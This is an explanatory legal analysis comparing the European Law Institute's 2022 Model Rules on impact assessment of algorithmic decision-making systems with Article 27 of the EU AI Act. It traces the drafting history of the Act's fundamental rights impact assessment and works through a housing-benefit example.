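# The European Law Institute's Model Rules on algorithmic impact assessment and Article 27 of the EU AI Act

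## What the ELI Model Rules require of a public authority

The European Law Institute (ELI) is an independent non-profit organisation of lawyers that drafts model laws and recommendations for legislators. The EU AI Act of 2024 is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 27 of the Act requires certain bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), an examination of how an AI system may affect people's rights, before they first use a high-risk system. ELI published model rules with a similar duty for public authorities in early 2022, when the European Commission's proposal for the Act did not include one. Whether ELI's rules influenced Article 27 is an open question.

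The European Law Institute (ELI) has no power to make law. Its *2022 Activity Report* lists nearly 1,700 individual and 135 institutional members, including courts, law firms, universities and EU bodies. ELI began its work on public-sector algorithms in spring 2020 with a feasibility study. Its *Work on the ELI Feasibility Study on AI and Public Administration Advances* (2020) says the team looked at two existing procedures as possible models, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the environmental impact assessment that precedes large building projects. The full project ran from May 2020 to February 2022 and was chaired by Marek Wierzbowski, a Polish lawyer and professor. Three reporters led the drafting, the French administrative judge Marc Clément and the law professors Paul Craig and Jens-Peter Schneider. ELI's Council approved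 the draft on 22 January 2022 in *Council Decision CD 2022/2* (2022), subject to a vote of the members, and the adopted text was available to download by 4 March.

The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) have 16 articles, four annexes and a commentary. They take the form of a statute so that a legislature can enact them, and they bind nobody until one does. They apply to algorithmic decision-making systems (ADMS), meaning any computational process that makes a public authority's decision or supports the official who makes it. The Model Rules use this term instead of "artificial intelligence" because people can argue about whether a given program is AI, and because simpler programs can do harm too. "Decision" is also defined broadly and includes warnings, advice, secret surveillance and the choice of where to put cameras.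 The rules cover courts only in their administrative work, because oversight by an outside authority would conflict with judicial independence.

The duties fall on the "implementing authority", the public authority that uses a system or intends to use one. If a finance ministry orders local tax offices to use a system, the ministry is responsible for the assessment.

### Which systems need an assessment

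Articles 1 and 4 sort systems into three groups. Annex 1 lists systems that always need an assessment, with a separate list of those that always count as high risk. Annex 2 lists exempt systems. All other systems go through screening, a questionnaire whose answers add up to a risk score.

Both annexes are empty. ELI regarded their contents as a political choice and left it to legislatures. The commentary suggests facial recognition, systems that determine who is eligible for social security and some kinds of predictive policing for Annex 1, and spell-checkers, antivirus software and common chatbots for Annex 2. It also suggests using Annex 2, sparingly, for national security systems that cannot be subjected to public scrutiny. The choice matters because a legislature could put its welfare-fraud software into Annex 2 and still have adopted the Model Rules in full. The Polish legal scholar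 Igor Gontarz, who examined the rules from the standpoint of administrative courts, also counts the two lists among the matters that each state would have to settle for itself (Gontarz (2023), in *Judicial Review of Automated Administrative Decision-making*).

Annex 3 shows how screening would work, with a few sample questions and values. Suppose an authority wants to use a system whose algorithm is a trade secret and whose decisions are difficult to reverse. It has consulted the affected communities about its definition of fairness, and another authority has already assessed the same system.

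| Answer | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is secret | +1 | 1 |
| The effect is difficult to reverse | +2 | 3 |
| The authority consulted affected communities | −1 | 2 |
| Another authority has assessed the same system | −10 | −8 |

The rules provide for three outcomes. Low risk requires no assessment, substantial risk requires one, and high risk requires one with expert audit and public consultation. ELI set no thresholds between them and gave the values only as examples, so nobody can tell what a score of −8 would mean. ELI's team wrote that it lacked the technical expertise and the political legitimacy to weight the questions, and advised governments to bring in experts and practitioners.

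ELI deliberately made the deduction in the last row large. It wanted an earlier assessment to count for more than any single question, on the ground that a system already in wide use poses less risk, and it tied the size of the deduction to the maximum possible score. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with ELI's warning elsewhere in the commentary that a failure does more damage when a few central systems replace many separate decision-makers. If the first assessment missed a fault, every later authority using the system would still receive the deduction despite the fault.

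Scoring in the Canadian questionnaire on which ELI modelled Annex 3 is much stricter than in ELI's sketch, which neither caps the reduction for safeguards nor sets fixed boundaries between impact levels. The May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 questions on safeguards. A department's risk score falls by 15% if it earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, and otherwise does not fall at all. The resulting score is assigned to one of four impact levels, with boundaries at 25, 50 and 75% of the maximum.

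Whatever the result of the screening, the authority must publish its answers online within two weeks and send them to the supervisory authority. The public therefore learns even about systems that do not need a full assessment, unless Annex 2 exempts them from screening.

An authority must carry out the assessment before it deploys the system, with one exception. Under Article 1(4), it may deploy first if the system responds to an imminent public emergency, delay would significantly harm the system's purpose, and the risk of going ahead does not outweigh the risk of waiting. The authority must then carry out the assessment immediately after it starts using the system. The team had in mind Covid-19 systems for contact tracing and vaccination appointments. General threats of crime or terrorism do not qualify.

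### The report

An authority that has to assess a system may begin with scoping (Article 5), a preliminary look at which issues matter most and how much detail they need. It can consult experts and representatives of the public, or ask the supervisory authority to do the scoping. If the supervisory authority does it, the assessing authority must give reasons for any departure from the result. Scoping sets priorities but cannot remove a topic from the report.

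Article 6 prescribes the report's contents. The authority first describes how the system's developers built it, what data they trained and tested it on, what public objective it serves and which other digital systems it connects to. The authority then assesses whether the system works. ELI's team included this assessment with two opposite mistakes in mind: public debate that focuses on risk at the expense of benefits, and authorities that adopt systems uncritically and waste money on them.

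The impact assessment extends well beyond individual rights. Privacy, non-discrimination and the right to good administration (a fair hearing, reasons for a decision, access to one's file) come first, but the authority must also consider effects on democracy, society and the environment. One question in Annex 4, which turns Article 6 into a questionnaire, is whether the system could harm elections or public discourse. The authority must also consider whether its own staff will accept the system and whether they will trust it too much or too little. The longer of the annex's two versions includes further questions on whether the system could de-skill employees or reduce the number needed, and whether the authority consulted them beforehand.

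The report next covers safeguards, including human oversight, data quality, accuracy across different groups of people, security, explainability and redress for harm. The authority then determines the risk level, which may differ from the screening result, and judges whether using the system is necessary and proportionate. This includes asking whether there are reasonable alternatives, and the longer questionnaire mentions solutions that use no algorithmic decision-making. The report ends with a reasoned statement on legality. The team put it last so that officials would think about all the effects of a system before focusing on compliance.

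The system does not have to meet any of these criteria. An authority that finds full transparency too expensive can record that, with its reasons, and proceed. It may use a different questionnaire if it justifies any substantial deviation, and it can reuse a DPIA or a similar document for the parts that overlap (Article 3). The report must be understandable to the public or come with a summary that is.

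Whoever built the system will have much of the necessary information. Article 7 therefore requires the system provider and any data suppliers to give the authority everything it needs for the report. The authority and the provider set up a joint project team, and the authority's own staff run the final tests on equipment it actually uses. Since the provider is often a private company, the authority must write these obligations into the procurement contract.

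### Expert audit and public consultation

For a system of substantial risk, the authority can now publish its report. High-risk systems must go through two more stages. A system is high risk if Annex 1 lists it as such or if the authority reaches that conclusion in its report. The authority therefore decides for itself whether an unlisted system will be audited, which gives it an obvious incentive to rate the system leniently. The main check is the supervisory authority, which receives the report and can investigate it.

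Under Article 10, an independent expert board audits the report for accuracy, adequacy and completeness. The supervisory authority appoints the board's members through an open procedure, and nobody with ties to the implementing authority or the suppliers may take part. The experts have access to the system, including its source code and its training and test data, and can try it out, but they do not audit the whole system because ELI thought that would take too long. In their audit report, they can point out missing steps, unforeseen risks or weak safeguards, and the implementing authority may respond or amend its own report.

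The authority must then consult the public (Article 11). It puts its report and the audit online, leaving out any protected secrets, and gives the public at least 30 days to comment. It must make sure that people specifically affected by the system can take part, and it may hold a hearing. Other public bodies with a stake in the matter, such as the data protection authority, also get a chance to give their opinion.

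The authority then has to consider what it has heard and give a reasoned final opinion on whether to introduce the system (Article 12). According to the commentary, the assessment "results in a report and not a licence". Using a system without a mandatory assessment is illegal, but an authority that has done the assessment properly can decide to introduce the system even if the experts and most of the public were against it. The statement on legality does not settle whether the system is lawful. If the authority goes ahead despite objections, those objections and its answers to them are on the public record.

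### Publication, review and enforcement

Article 13 requires the final report to stay online for as long as the authority uses the system and for at least a year afterwards. The authority may redact secrets, but the supervisory authority always receives the full version. The supervisory authority also keeps a public register of screening results, consultations and reports.

The authority must review the system after its first six months in use, unless it has done so in the preceding three months, and every two years after the last review (Article 14). It must also review the system whenever there are signs of a substantial harm not foreseen in the report. The University of Freiburg's *European Regulatory Approach to Trustworthy AI in Public Administration* (2022) connects these repeated reviews with machine learning, whose risks can change while a system is in use. If experts audited the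 first report, they also see the amended one. A second public consultation is voluntary, unless the system is first found to be high risk during the review.

An independent supervisory authority enforces the rules (Article 15). A state could give this role to its existing data protection authority. The supervisory authority can open investigations and demand information, including secrets. If it finds that an assessment is missing or improper, it first recommends a remedy. If the implementing authority ignores the recommendation, the supervisory authority can go to court or, where the constitution permits, order the implementing authority to stop using the system. It cannot overturn a decision that followed a proper assessment, whatever the assessment found.

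Article 16 lets affected members of the public, and qualifying non-governmental organisations, complain to the supervisory authority that a system has had no proper assessment. The authority normally has three months to decide. A court can then review a rejection, a failure to decide, or the continued use of a system after a recommendation to stop. Separately, a person can challenge an individual decision in court on the ground that an unassessed system made or supported it.

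This would be a real change for some countries. Gontarz explains that Polish administrative courts can quash a single decision but cannot rule on the automated system behind it. From 2014, Poland automatically sorted unemployed people into three profiles, one of which offered no attractive form of help, and kept both the questions and the algorithm secret. Panoptykon, a non-governmental organisation, eventually obtained the questions through a freedom-of-information request, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal, rather than an administrative court, struck down the rules on data collection. Under the Model Rules, experts would have examined the algorithm before launch if the system had counted as high risk. A complaint would have led to a decision by the supervisory authority, which an administrative court can review.

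Gontarz finds this convincing. But the court would still consider only whether the assessment was done properly. If an authority had candidly reported that its system put single mothers at a disadvantage and had used it anyway, Article 16 would not help those mothers, who would have to rely on ordinary discrimination law.

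## What the legislative record shows about the origin of Article 27

The European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 did not include a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). It placed most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, and much lighter duties on the organisations that use them, called "users" in the proposal and "deployers" in the final Act. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, counts the FRIA among the most contentious parts of the legislative process. To become law, the FRIA needed the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

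### How the duty entered Parliament's text

Campaigners had already asked for an assessment when ELI finished its Model Rules. In November 2021, 123 civil society organisations issued a joint statement with nine recommendations for the Act. One concerned the duties of organisations using high-risk systems, and Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* describes an assessment before deployment as the crucial duty in that recommendation. The adopted version of the Model Rules came later, by early March 2022.

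On 31 March Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, a member of Parliament (MEP), tabled a proposal for the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), which the European Parliament (2022) printed among the amendments to the bill. It suggested a separate directive on impact assessments for AI in the workplace, to protect workers through collective agreements or national law. The proposal did not concern public administration, ELI's subject, but it shows that impact assessment was on the S&D group's agenda by then. In April the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a non-governmental organisation, published a full draft of a general duty in *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*. It would have required every user of an AI system to assess the system's effects before putting it into use.

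Parliament had given the bill to its internal market and civil liberties committees. Their draft report of 20 April 2022 added several duties for users of high-risk systems. Users had to ensure human oversight and tell people when a system helped make decisions about them, and public authorities had to register their use of such systems. The draft did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment. Fair Trials and its partners objected to the omission and pointed out that members of the Dutch parliament had approved a motion to make such assessments mandatory.

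The draft report that Brando Benifei and a fellow rapporteur presented in April did not include a fundamental rights impact assessment. When the committees debated some 3,000 amendments on 30 June, the S&D group argued for one before the use of any high-risk system, and several other groups agreed. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* quotes Benifei, the Italian S&D member who was steering the bill through the internal market committee, as calling the assessment "a crucial point that is missing in the Commission's proposal".

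This sequence does not fit well with a simple account of ELI's influence. The Model Rules had been available for almost seven weeks when the rapporteurs released a draft without the duty. This is only weak evidence against ELI's influence, since the rapporteurs may have written most of the draft by early March. But the change came between late April and the end of June, when campaigners were pressing MEPs about this omission.

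The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 6 December 2022. Parliament's version was ready by 11 May 2023, and the full Parliament adopted it on 14 June. The official text of that vote, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), includes Amendment 413. This amendment added Article 29a, which required deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before putting it into use.

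### Whose wording Parliament used

*A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues* (Waem and Demircan, 2023) reproduces the contents list of Article 29a, much of which matches the ECNL draft of fourteen months earlier. The table compares the two and shows what happened to each element in the final negotiation.

| Element | ECNL draft, April 2022 | Article 29a, June 2023 | After the negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
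| Who must assess | Users of any AI system | Deployers of listed high-risk systems, except critical infrastructure | Mainly public bodies and private providers of public services |
| Intended purpose | Included | Same wording | Kept |
| Where and for how long | "geographic and temporal scope" | Same wording | Period and frequency only |
| People affected | Categories of people and groups likely to be affected | Same wording | Kept |
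| Legality | Check against EU and national law | Check against fundamental rights law | Dropped |
| Vulnerable groups | Specific risks of harm | Specific risks of harm | Risks to affected people, with no separate item for vulnerable groups |
| Environment | Foreseeable impact, including energy use | Foreseeable adverse impact | Dropped |
| Mitigation | Clear steps and their likely effectiveness | Detailed plan | Measures in case risks materialise |
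| Outside input | Notify named bodies and seek their input | Notify the same bodies and allow six weeks | Optional |

The two texts match too closely for coincidence. Their items on purpose, scope and affected people are identical. Both list the same bodies to notify, in the same order: "equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, social partners and data protection agencies". Both also require the deployer to carry out the assessment together with any DPIA and publish one as an addendum to the other, although they differ on which document is the addendum.

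The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) may not have been the first to write these words. Civil society groups divided the drafting among themselves, and ECNL refers to a companion amendment by AlgorithmWatch. Fair Trials links to a coalition paper on users' obligations whose file name is dated 17 February 2022. If that date is right, the coalition was already drafting about two weeks before the Model Rules came out. Whoever wrote it first, the wording reached Parliament through civil society.

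Parliament changed the campaigners' proposal. It confined the duty to high-risk systems, dropped an item on other harm to the public interest, and exempted small and medium-sized companies from the consultation. It also added an item on governance, covering human oversight, complaints and redress. The Model Rules require a public authority to report on oversight and redress too, so Parliament could have taken this item from ELI. A simpler explanation is that MEPs drew on the committees' draft report of April 2022, which already contained human oversight duties for users and a right to complain to national authorities.

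The environmental item is no better as evidence of ELI's influence, because ELI's report and the ECNL draft both cover environmental effects. Article 29a's list doesn't include the screening score or the independent expert board, the two parts of the Model Rules whose presence there would be hard to explain without ELI.

### What the trilogue changed

Parliament adopted the duty to carry out the assessment, as Article 29a, on 14 June 2023, the day the trilogue opened. The trilogue is the closed negotiation in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text of an EU law. The negotiators narrowed this duty, and the three institutions reached political agreement in December. The common claim that negotiators added the assessment in trilogue is therefore wrong.

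Palmiotto (2024), in *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, traced the Act through the institutions and found that the trilogue was pivotal for fundamental rights and that Parliament succeeded in raising the overall level of protection. The fundamental rights impact assessment went beyond the Commission's proposal and survived the trilogue, but it was smaller than the version Parliament had proposed.

The Council responded to Parliament's Article 29a with three options. The first kept Parliament's model but limited it to matters not covered elsewhere in the Act. The second had deployers send information to the authority on a template, such as an online form. The third dropped the separate article and merged the assessment into the other requirements for high-risk systems. All three restricted the duty to public authorities. By November 2023, Waem and Demircan considered it certain that the final Act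 would include some form of assessment, and expected Parliament to fight the restriction.

Parliament kept its separate article, but the final duty applies to only a small part of the private sector. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, attributes the narrower scope to pressure from the Council and the Commission. The final article also requires the Commission's AI Office to draw up a questionnaire template, which resembles the Council's second option.

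The final Article 27 omits several details of Parliament's text. Mantelero regrets the loss of the mitigation plan and the explicit reference to vulnerable groups. He calls it a mistaken attempt to lighten the burden on deployers, who will now have to work out for themselves what a proper assessment needs. Consultation remains only in recital 96, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, under which deployers "could involve" affected groups and independent experts where appropriate. Campaigners say that negotiators removed the binding requirement to consult at the last stage.

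Restricting the duty to mostly public bodies brought it closer to the Model Rules, which apply only to public authorities. The Council justified the restriction by arguing that private companies would face similar obligations under the EU's planned directive on corporate due diligence, so the similarity alone does not establish ELI's influence. The duty also covers banks and insurers, whom the Model Rules do not cover.

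Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024), and the regulation is dated 13 June 2024. By then, Article 29a had become Article 27. In 2026 Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a position that would delay the rules on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*.

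### What ELI asked the legislature to do

The European Law Institute (ELI) made two recommendations about the AI Act in the Reporters' Preface to the Model Rules, when the Commission's draft of the Act was under discussion. The recommendations depended on whether the EU has the power to make national authorities carry out algorithmic impact assessments, a legal question that ELI left open. ELI wrote that, as the law stood, this power belonged to the member states. It considered the EU's power clear only for the EU's own institutions and agencies.

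ELI therefore recommended that the Act include "opening clauses", which would allow member states to enact national assessment rules along the lines of the Model Rules. ELI argued that this would not unduly burden the common market, because an impact assessment does not concern the production or marketing of AI and sets no substantive standards for it. If a closer analysis showed that the EU did have the power, ELI favoured introducing the Model Rules throughout the EU. Member states could still adjust which systems always need an assessment and which are exempt.

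The Act has no opening clause of this kind. Its first recital says that the regulation prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to. The Act explicitly authorises national laws that protect workers better, but not broader impact assessments by public authorities.

Gill-Pedro argues that member states have this freedom anyway. Since nobody has to deploy a high-risk system, the argument goes, an authority that may refuse one may also examine it more thoroughly than Article 27 demands before accepting it. Article 27 would then be a minimum, unlike the Act's rules for providers, which member states cannot tighten. Gill-Pedro compares the authority's choice to the "selling arrangements" in *Keck*, a 1993 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that national rules on how goods are sold generally do not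 restrict free movement if they treat all traders alike. A stricter assessment likewise leaves the provider free to market the system.

This is close to ELI's reasoning in 2022, and it is persuasive when an authority chooses to do more. A national statute that required every authority to carry out ELI's expert audit and public consultation is a harder case, because a provider could call it a restriction on use, which the recital expressly mentions. Gill-Pedro acknowledges the tension with the recital and responds by reading the Act in light of its internal market purpose. If the Court of Justice agreed, member states would have the freedom ELI wanted, even though the Act lacks the clause ELI requested.

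ELI's second recommendation, for an EU-wide version of the Model Rules, was somewhat more successful, but only in the broad sense that there is now an EU-wide duty. Article 27 requires national authorities across the EU to carry out an assessment, so the legislature evidently thought it had the power to impose one. But Article 27 adopts neither the Model Rules' procedure nor their coverage of software that is not AI. Member states also cannot adjust the list of high-risk systems, which the Commission has the power to update.

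Because ELI had doubts about EU competence, its immediate proposal was to let member states legislate. But the campaigners asked from the outset for a duty in the Act itself, and Parliament adopted one.

### The case for ELI's influence

The best evidence for ELI's influence is its contact with EU officials. Its advisory committee included Joanna Goodey and David Reichel, from the research and data unit of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and Alexia Maniaki-Griva, who headed the ex-ante impact assessment unit in Parliament's research service. The committee met the project team in October 2020, June 2021 and October 2021. ELI also presented its work to EU bodies. Some officials therefore knew about the project before MEPs took up the assessment, and could have passed the idea on.

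The advisory committee existed to advise ELI's drafters, so ideas may well have travelled from the officials to ELI rather than the other way. The Agency for Fundamental Rights had published its own report on AI, *Getting the Future Right*, in 2020, and Mantelero cites it among works on risk and impact assessment. The unit in Parliament's research service deals with impact assessments of proposed EU laws, not an authority's assessment of its software, and it does not draft amendments for MEPs. ELI also warned readers not to take ELI's report as representing the views of the committee members' employers.

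The timing is also consistent with influence from either ELI or the civil society campaign. ELI published in early 2022, MEPs took up the duty that summer, and Parliament adopted it the following year. The campaign began earlier, and its wording appears in the result. MEPs also had working examples outside ELI. The Dutch interior ministry had developed an impact assessment on human rights and algorithms, which ECNL cited as proof that governments were willing to impose such duties on users. ECNL, which did not mention ELI, also pointed to the DPIA that many public bodies already had to carry out and to a trial of an impact assessment framework by Facebook and ten European start-ups.

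In Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (3 April 2024), a civil society coalition wrote that it had "successfully convinced EU institutions of the need for fundamental rights impact assessments". The statement's contributors included people from ECNL, AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and European Digital Rights. Campaigners have an interest in reporting success, so the claim would be weak evidence by itself, but the overlap between ECNL's draft and Article 29a supports it. The coalition also acknowledged defeats, including the loss of mandatory consultation and the exceptions to publication for police and migration authorities.

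ELI could still have played a smaller part. An MEP or adviser who had seen the Model Rules might have found the campaigners' proposal more respectable because a body of judges and professors had worked out something similar. This kind of influence would not show in the wording, so the evidence would have to come from someone involved or from a document that mentions ELI.

A search found no mention of ELI as a source of Article 27. Mantelero discusses the roots of the assessment and examines models from Canada, the Netherlands, the Alan Turing Institute and UNESCO, but never refers to ELI. Gill-Pedro, in recounting the drafting history, credits Parliament's amendment and does not name ELI as a source. The search also covered ECNL's amendments, the Fair Trials and Amnesty statements, Waem and Demircan's report from the trilogue and Agence Europe's report of the June 2022 debate. Mantelero's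 omission is the most significant, because a survey of existing models would be expected to include the Model Rules. The search did not cover the Act's recitals, the committee reports, Palmiotto's full study or the written justifications for the roughly 3,000 amendments. An MEP who had borrowed from ELI would most likely have said so in one of those justifications.

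## How Article 27 differs from the Model Rules

None of the drafting documents discussed above names ELI, but MEPs could have borrowed from the Model Rules without acknowledging it. If they did, the wording of Article 27 might show it. Both texts require public bodies to assess a system before using it, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because EU data protection and environmental law already required assessments in advance. Stronger evidence would be something in Article 27 that MEPs were unlikely to have found outside the Model Rules.

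### What Article 27 requires

Article 27(1) requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to carry out a FRIA for almost every use in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment, exam grading, policing and border control. Other private companies must do so only if they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The paragraph exempts AI used in critical infrastructure, such as systems that manage road traffic or the supply of water and electricity. It also does not cover AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

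The assessment has six elements. The deployer describes (a) the process in which it will use the system and (b) how long and how often it will use it. It identifies (c) the categories of people likely to be affected and (d) the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the information the provider supplies. It also describes (e) its human oversight and (f) what it will do if those risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

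Under Article 27(2), the duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. It must update the information if it "considers" that any of the six elements listed in Article 27(1) has changed, so the deployer decides whether to update it.

Article 27(3) requires the deployer to notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, of the assessment's results. The deployer does not need the authority's approval or have to wait for a reply. The deployer may be exempt from notification when the authority has, for exceptional reasons such as public security, allowed a system onto the market without the usual checks. Even then, the deployer must do the assessment before using the system, whereas ELI's emergency clause allows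 an authority to postpone the assessment.

Recital 96, which is non-binding, suggests involving affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, who could also help design the response to risks. Article 49(3) and Annex VIII require public authorities to enter a summary of the FRIA's findings in an EU database before they use the system. Police, migration and border authorities register in a closed section of the database and omit the summary. Banks and insurers don't have to register a summary, so the public may never learn what their assessments found.

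### Timing and template

Article 27 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to its recitals, the delay was needed because technical standards and guidance were late and member states were slow to set up their enforcement authorities.

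The high-risk rules apply to an older system only once its design changes significantly. A system counts as older if a provider put one of the same type and model on the EU market before 2 December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private deployers have no final deadline. On this wording, a bank could start using an older credit-scoring system in 2029 without a FRIA if the design had not changed significantly.

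The Omnibus also rewrote paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 27. Paragraph 4 originally made the FRIA a complement to any DPIA that already met some of the same obligations. Deployers may now refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. Paragraph 5 requires the Commission's AI Office to develop a questionnaire template, which must now allow for both options. The six elements and the list of deployers are unchanged.

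As of December 2026, the template exists only as a draft. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November, invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asks deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. The draft's questions follow the structure of Article 27(1). Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission plans to offer as an online tool.

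The AI Office wrote the draft template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, two of whose staff sat on ELI's advisory committee. ELI's ideas could conceivably reach deployers through the template. But it appeared more than two years after the Act, so it is not evidence of where Article 27 came from.

### The two texts compared

| | Model Rules | Article 27 and related provisions |
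|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None until a legislature adopts them | Binding EU law, applicable from December 2027 |
| Systems covered | Any computational process that makes or supports a public authority's decision | AI systems for Annex III uses, except critical infrastructure |
| Private bodies covered | Those with public functions, or providing public services under public control | Providers of public services; users of credit-scoring and life or health insurance systems |
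| Trigger | Listing in Annex 1, or the screening result | The system's legal category and the type of deployer |
| Contents | Effectiveness; effects on rights, democracy, society, environment and staff; safeguards; alternatives; legality | Process, duration and frequency, people affected, risks to them, oversight, response to harm |
| Outside audit | Expert board, for high-risk systems | None |
| Public consultation | At least 30 days, for high-risk systems | Optional |
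| Publication | Screening answers and full report, without secrets | Summary of findings, from public authorities only |
| Review | After six months, then every two years, and on signs of unforeseen harm | When the deployer considers the information out of date |
| Supervision | Independent authority that can act against a missing or improper assessment | Market surveillance authority that receives the results and can act against the system itself |
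| Remedies | Complaint, normally decided within three months, then court review | Complaint without a fixed deadline; right to an explanation of individual decisions |

Article 27 is less demanding than the non-binding Model Rules on most points compared, but it will bind about 27 national administrations. It also covers private lenders and insurers. The Model Rules exclude judicial work, but Article 27 probably covers courts, since Annex III includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law.

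The AI Act's enforcement powers are stronger than those in the Model Rules in one respect. Under Article 82, the market surveillance authority can demand changes to a high-risk system that endangers fundamental rights even if it complies with the Act, whereas ELI's supervisory authority cannot challenge the use of a system after a proper assessment. Penalties for skipping the FRIA are less certain. The Act lists the provisions whose breach can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the list includes deployers' general duties under Article 26 but not Article 27. The Omnibus added an entry to that list but left Article 27 out, so in most cases the penalty depends on national law.

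The European Law Institute wanted to cover a wider range of public-sector systems than the Act does. It considered Annex III of the Commission's draft a good starting point but too narrow, and recommended adding systems used by tax authorities and in environmental and economic law, as well as more kinds of infrastructure, such as rail and telecommunications. Article 27, by contrast, exempts infrastructure altogether.

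### A system that scores housing-benefit applicants

Suppose a city buys a new machine-learning system that scores applicants for housing benefit. Caseworkers will approve high scorers quickly and question the others more closely. The provider trained the system on past decisions by caseworkers who distrusted irregular incomes, so it gives seasonal workers low scores. Nobody at the city knows this. The city wants to start using the system in January 2028.

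The city must carry out a FRIA, because Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, and the Act's preamble mentions housing assistance. A provider can sometimes show that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people. The city describes how caseworkers will use the score in their decisions, how often it will use the system and who applies for the benefit. It then considers how the system could harm applicants, how caseworkers will oversee it and how people can complain.

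Whether the assessment mentions seasonal workers depends on what the city knows and what the provider has documented. The city sends the completed template to the market surveillance authority, registers a summary and can start using the system the same day. No outsider needs to have tested the system, because the Act lets the provider of a benefits system check its own compliance. The Omnibus notes that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that involve outside assessment bodies.

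Under the Model Rules, a legislature would probably have put the system in Annex 1, since ELI named social security eligibility as a typical candidate. The city would have to examine whether the system works better than its current procedure and whether reasonable alternatives exist. If the system counted as high risk, independent experts could submit pairs of test applications that differ only in income pattern. Tenants' groups and seasonal workers would then have at least 30 days to comment on the city's report and the audit. The city would have to review the system after six months of use.

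The Model Rules therefore give the city a much better chance of finding the fault in time. Neither text requires the city to abandon the system because of the assessment's findings. Once the system is running, a rejected seasonal worker may be better off under the Act, because Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. ELI's complaint procedure helps only if the assessment was missing or improper.

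### A simple benefit calculator

Suppose the city uses an ordinary program in which officials have written every rule. It subtracts 30% of monthly income above €1,000 from the rent, so a household with a rent of €700 and an income of €1,400 receives €580. If the programmer forgets the threshold, the program subtracts 30% of the whole income and the household receives €280. The program will repeat the mistake for every similar household.

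Article 27 almost certainly does not apply to the calculator. It covers only AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. According to recital 12, this definition excludes systems that automatically carry out operations under rules defined solely by people. The exclusion holds even though the calculator determines the same benefit as the scoring system and the error costs the household €300 a month.

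The calculator falls within the Model Rules' definition because it makes or supports a public authority's decision, but it might not need a full assessment. If a legislature had not listed it in either annex, the city would assess it with the screening questionnaire, and a transparent program with easily reversible effects might score as low risk. The city would still have to publish its answers.

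The Act can cover some rule-based software. The Omnibus added an annex of AI types for the bodies that check conformity, and one entry covers symbolic AI and "expert and knowledge-based systems". A program that draws conclusions from a large store of encoded legal knowledge might therefore count as AI even though nobody trained it on data. Lawyers could disagree about whether a particular program is such a system or just a calculator, the kind of dispute ELI wanted to avoid when it chose the broader term.

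### Does anything distinctive survive?

Much of what the two texts have in common is also in Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs data protection impact assessments. Article 35 requires a description of the planned processing, an assessment of risks to people's rights, measures to address those risks and a review if they change. It also allows one assessment to cover several similar operations, a forerunner of the reuse rule in Article 27. A drafter working from the GDPR alone would therefore have arrived at a similar outline, and the European Law Institute lists Article 35 among its sources.

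ELI's coverage of private bodies with public tasks also resembles Article 27's, but ELI took its definition from the INSPIRE Directive, a 2007 EU law on spatial data. The 2026 amendment on reusing parts of a DPIA brings Article 27 closer to ELI's Article 3, which lets existing documents replace parts of the report. However, avoiding duplicate paperwork is an obvious aim, and Parliament's Article 29a had already linked the DPIA to the fundamental rights impact assessment. The Omnibus's recitals do not explain the change or mention ELI.

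ELI drew its questionnaire mainly from the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, a 2020 checklist by an expert group that advised the Commission. It added and modified questions using a feasibility study by the Council of Europe's committee on AI and other documents. Criteria such as the duration and reversibility of a system's effects came partly from Canada's assessment tool. Footnotes to the questions cite these sources. MEPs and campaigners could consult all of these documents directly.

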